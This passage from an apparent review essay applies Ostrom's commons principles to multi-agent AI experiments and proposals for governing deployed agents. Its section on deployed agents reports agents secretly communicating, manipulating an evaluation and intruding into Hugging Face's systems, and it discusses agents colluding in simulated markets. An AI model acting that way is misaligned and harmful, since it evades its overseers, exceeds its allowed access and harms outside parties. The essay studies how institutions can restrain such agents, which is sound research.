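Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a formula by setting *w* to (*R*/200)²². Shares are then equal when the pool is full, but the equal part makes up only a third of the allocation at 190 units and a tenth at 180. The formula did about as well as the trained manager, with less inequality. A second manager, retrained on more data, produced a higher total than the formula, but players found the formula fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play with it again.

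Koster and colleagues' mechanism partly resembles Ostrom's principles, since its exclusions are short and reversible, like light sanctions, and its shares depend on the state of the resource. But the principles also concern who makes and applies the rules. Koster and colleagues call their mechanism top-down and deliberately studied players who could not talk, vote or punish one another. They also acknowledge that, unlike users of a typical commons, the players could not draw freely on the pool.

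The experiment therefore tests a mild form of the central control that Hardin recommended. It shows that this control can work well when the authority sees every contribution and the players cannot organise. To learn whether the players needed a manager, the researchers would have to add groups that could talk between rounds and divide the pool themselves.

### The experimenter as government

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom used the two herders to show how much central control depends on accurate information. A herder gains 1 by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so a certain fine of 2 is enough to prevent it. Now suppose that the authority fines an overgrazer with probability *y* and wrongly fines a restrained herder with probability *x*. Restraint pays only if

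2*y* − 2*x* > 1.

An authority that judges each herder correctly 70% of the time fails this test, because 1.4 − 0.6 is only 0.8. Both herders overgraze and each expects to pay 1.4 in fines, which leaves them worse off than with no authority. To pass, the authority has to be right more than 75% of the time.

Researchers rarely face this problem, because their programs make no such mistakes. Hertz and colleagues note that researchers specify the environment, which makes them a kind of government in every simulated commons, even one that appears to have none.

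The experimenter usually fixes the membership, so outsiders cannot harvest the resource. Each reward goes to the right agent, and other agents cannot steal it afterwards. An agent given a time-out cannot refuse it, and it lasts exactly as many steps as the program specifies. Even in the 1992 experiments with people, players decided whom to fine, but the experimenters made sure that the target paid.

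The experimenter also restores the resource. Perolat and colleagues' game puts back every apple when an episode ends, and Koster's pool returns to 200 units when a new game begins. These resets can reward agents for destroying the resource. In a 12-month game on the lake, a group that knows the end date catches the most by taking 50 tons in each of the first 11 months and all 100 in the last. It catches 650 tons, while a group that leaves the lake in good condition catches 600. Agents that can't tell when the episode will end can't plan for this, but if they empty the lake, it is still refilled before long.

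Restoring the resource between episodes can also affect which institutions seem necessary. The agents that learned to farm succeeded in larger groups when each episode continued from the last, so an experimenter who always restores the resource may underestimate what agents can sustain by themselves.

### Granting or refusing the right to organise

An authority can recognise a community's institutions only if the community has institutions and the authority could refuse to recognise them. Most artificial commons fail the first condition because their agents cannot make rules. Where agents can make rules, the experimenter has decided in advance which ones will take effect and treats every group the same way.

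Rehm's law-making lake comes closest to meeting both conditions. Its checker could reject a law, but it applied the same technical tests to all groups. The version with a single ruler gave power to one member of the group, so it had no outside authority either. Niranjani and colleagues compared imposed constitutions with ones that agents wrote, but groups with an imposed constitution had no rules of their own for anyone to overturn. None of these agent communities has had its right to organise granted or denied.

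An experiment could let every group make laws and vary only how an outside authority responds. In one condition, the authority would help enforce the group's laws. In another, it would ignore them, leaving members to enforce them alone. In a third, it would annul laws at random, and in a fourth, it would impose its own quota. If the authority annuls each law with a probability of 30% at the end of every month, a law lasts 3.3 months on average. Agents that expect this have much less reason to put effort into writing good laws.

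An imposed quota might fail simply because it is a bad quota. To rule this out, the experimenter could take the laws that one group wrote for itself and impose them on a matching group. Both groups would then have the same laws, and any difference in compliance would come from who had chosen them. Agents must be able to break these laws, and the state of the lake should carry over from one game to the next.

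Reinforcement learners that maximize only their own reward should respond to a law the same way whether they made it or outsiders imposed it, once they have learned what happens to offenders. Language-model agents might respond differently, because their training data contains a lot about consent and about resentment of outsiders.

### Layers of rules and layers of groups

*AgentCity*, the blockchain economy designed by Ruan and Zhang, has a layer of procedural contracts between its human-written foundation and the agents' own laws, which matches Ostrom's three levels of rules. Those levels are distinct from her eighth principle, which concerns organised groups inside larger organised groups. An experiment on that principle would need at least two lakes with fish moving between them, so that one group's catch affected the other's and the groups had something to settle together.

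Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, offers a theory of such layers for firms that use AI agents. It starts from the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads when both individuals and groups can grow at different rates. If *w* is growth and *π* is the trait, then

(average *w*) × (change in average *π*) = (covariance of *w* and *π* between groups) + (average covariance within groups).

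Suppose a firm has two teams of ten agents, and copies agents and teams that do well. Eight agents in the first team use shared computing time sparingly, but only two do in the second. The rest are greedy. In the first team, each sparing agent becomes 2 agents on average and each greedy one becomes 2.5. In the second, they become 0.5 and 1. The sparing share therefore falls in both teams, from 80% to 76% in the first and from 20% to 11% in the second. Yet it rises from 50% to 57% across the firm, because the first team grows to 21 agents while the second shrinks to 9. In the Price equation, the between-group term is 0.18 and the within-group term is −0.08.

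A rule inside a team, such as a penalty for waste, changes the second term, while a rule about which teams may expand changes the first. Harré treats Ostrom's principles as rules of this kind, which align agents' interests with those of the larger organisation. The paper develops the idea through theory and case studies but does not test whether learning agents would create or keep such layers.

### Institutions for deployed agents

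*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed their own conventions. They also organised attempts to manipulate the evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

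These agents had organised themselves, but nobody would argue that OpenAI should have respected their right to do so. Ostrom's principle was not meant for such a case. In *Governing the Commons* she assumed that users could not affect market prices and did little harm to people outside the group. Agents that work on the open internet may meet neither condition.

Firms that collude to limit their output, for example, behave much like fishers who agree on a quota, but their customers pay higher prices as a result. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built an outside institution to stop language-model agents from colluding in simulated markets. A public document, which the agents cannot change, lists permitted states, penalties and ways to return to good standing. A separate program looks for evidence of coordination and applies the consequences. Severe collusion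 fell from 50% to 5.6%, while just telling the agents not to collude brought no reliable improvement. This is evidence that enforced outside rules can restrain agents, at least in a simulated market, but it doesn't support self-government, since the agents had no part in making the rules.

Most other proposals have less evidence behind them. Törnberg sets out seven principles for AI institutions, drawing on Ostrom among others. They include contributing to shared goods, authority that agents can contest, and human control over the goals. In a scientific journal for AI agents, for example, an operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent) would earn credits when its agents reviewed papers well, and spend them to submit a paper. Törnberg has built such a journal, but presents the principles as hypotheses and proposes testing them by placing matched populations of agents under different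 rules.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations by who can act when something goes wrong. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations share an environment, they need common rules, and none can control the whole environment alone. The open internet has no central authority, and any governance comes from many overlapping bodies. This is a framework for analysis rather than a test, but it shows where Ostrom's last two principles might apply. The organisations in a shared environment could form a self-governing community, like fishers who share a fishery, and their agents would correspond to the boats.

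Such a community needs to know who owns each boat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which reports on a 2026 workshop, calls for standard identities for agents, registries of models and continuous monitoring. Ruan and Zhang propose tracing every agent to a human owner, who would receive its rewards and penalties. They argue that if each agent serves its owner and most owners are reasonable, the whole population of agents will serve human interests.

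Making owners responsible for their agents helps only if the owners also have to pay for the harm to others. Without that rule, five fishers sharing a lake could each own a perfectly obedient agent, and each agent would still have reason to overfish on its owner's behalf.

### Penalties for agents that can be replaced

Unlike a fisher who loses a licence, a banned agent can return under a new name, because its operator can delete it and start an identical copy. Törnberg therefore places accountability on operators, with records of what each agent did and which model it used.

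A ban deters cheating only if the operator loses more from the ban than it gains from the cheating. Suppose an agent on the lake can take 10 tons of fish a month honestly, or take 50 tons in one month and then be banned. Cheating brings 40 extra tons. If a replacement can start fishing at once, the operator loses nothing from the ban. If all newcomers, including honest ones, have to wait, the ban deters cheating only when the wait is longer than four months, or eight if the group catches only half of the cheats.

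Graduated sanctions are also harder to apply when one operator runs many agents. If a thousand copies of an agent each commit one small offence, each receives only a first warning. The penalties rise only if offences are recorded against the operator. But then an operator with many well-behaved agents may be penalised for a fault in one of them, and somebody has to decide whether to count a thousand identical errors as one offence or a thousand.

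Agents that do not remember a penalty pose a different problem. *Deliberative Curation*, the protocol for shared knowledge bases, handles it by restricting what those agents can do. A simulation with 100 agents gives some support to the protocol's voting rules. Under moderately difficult conditions, 82.6% of the entries it accepted were correct, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. The simulation never used the graduated sanctions, so they remain untested.

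*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that researchers should study sanctions together with whatever makes them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. To do so, they could compare three matched populations, penalising agents that keep their memory and identity in the first, penalising agents that their operators may replace in the second, and charging the operators directly in the third. If offences fell only in the third, the operators, not the agents, would be responding to the institution.
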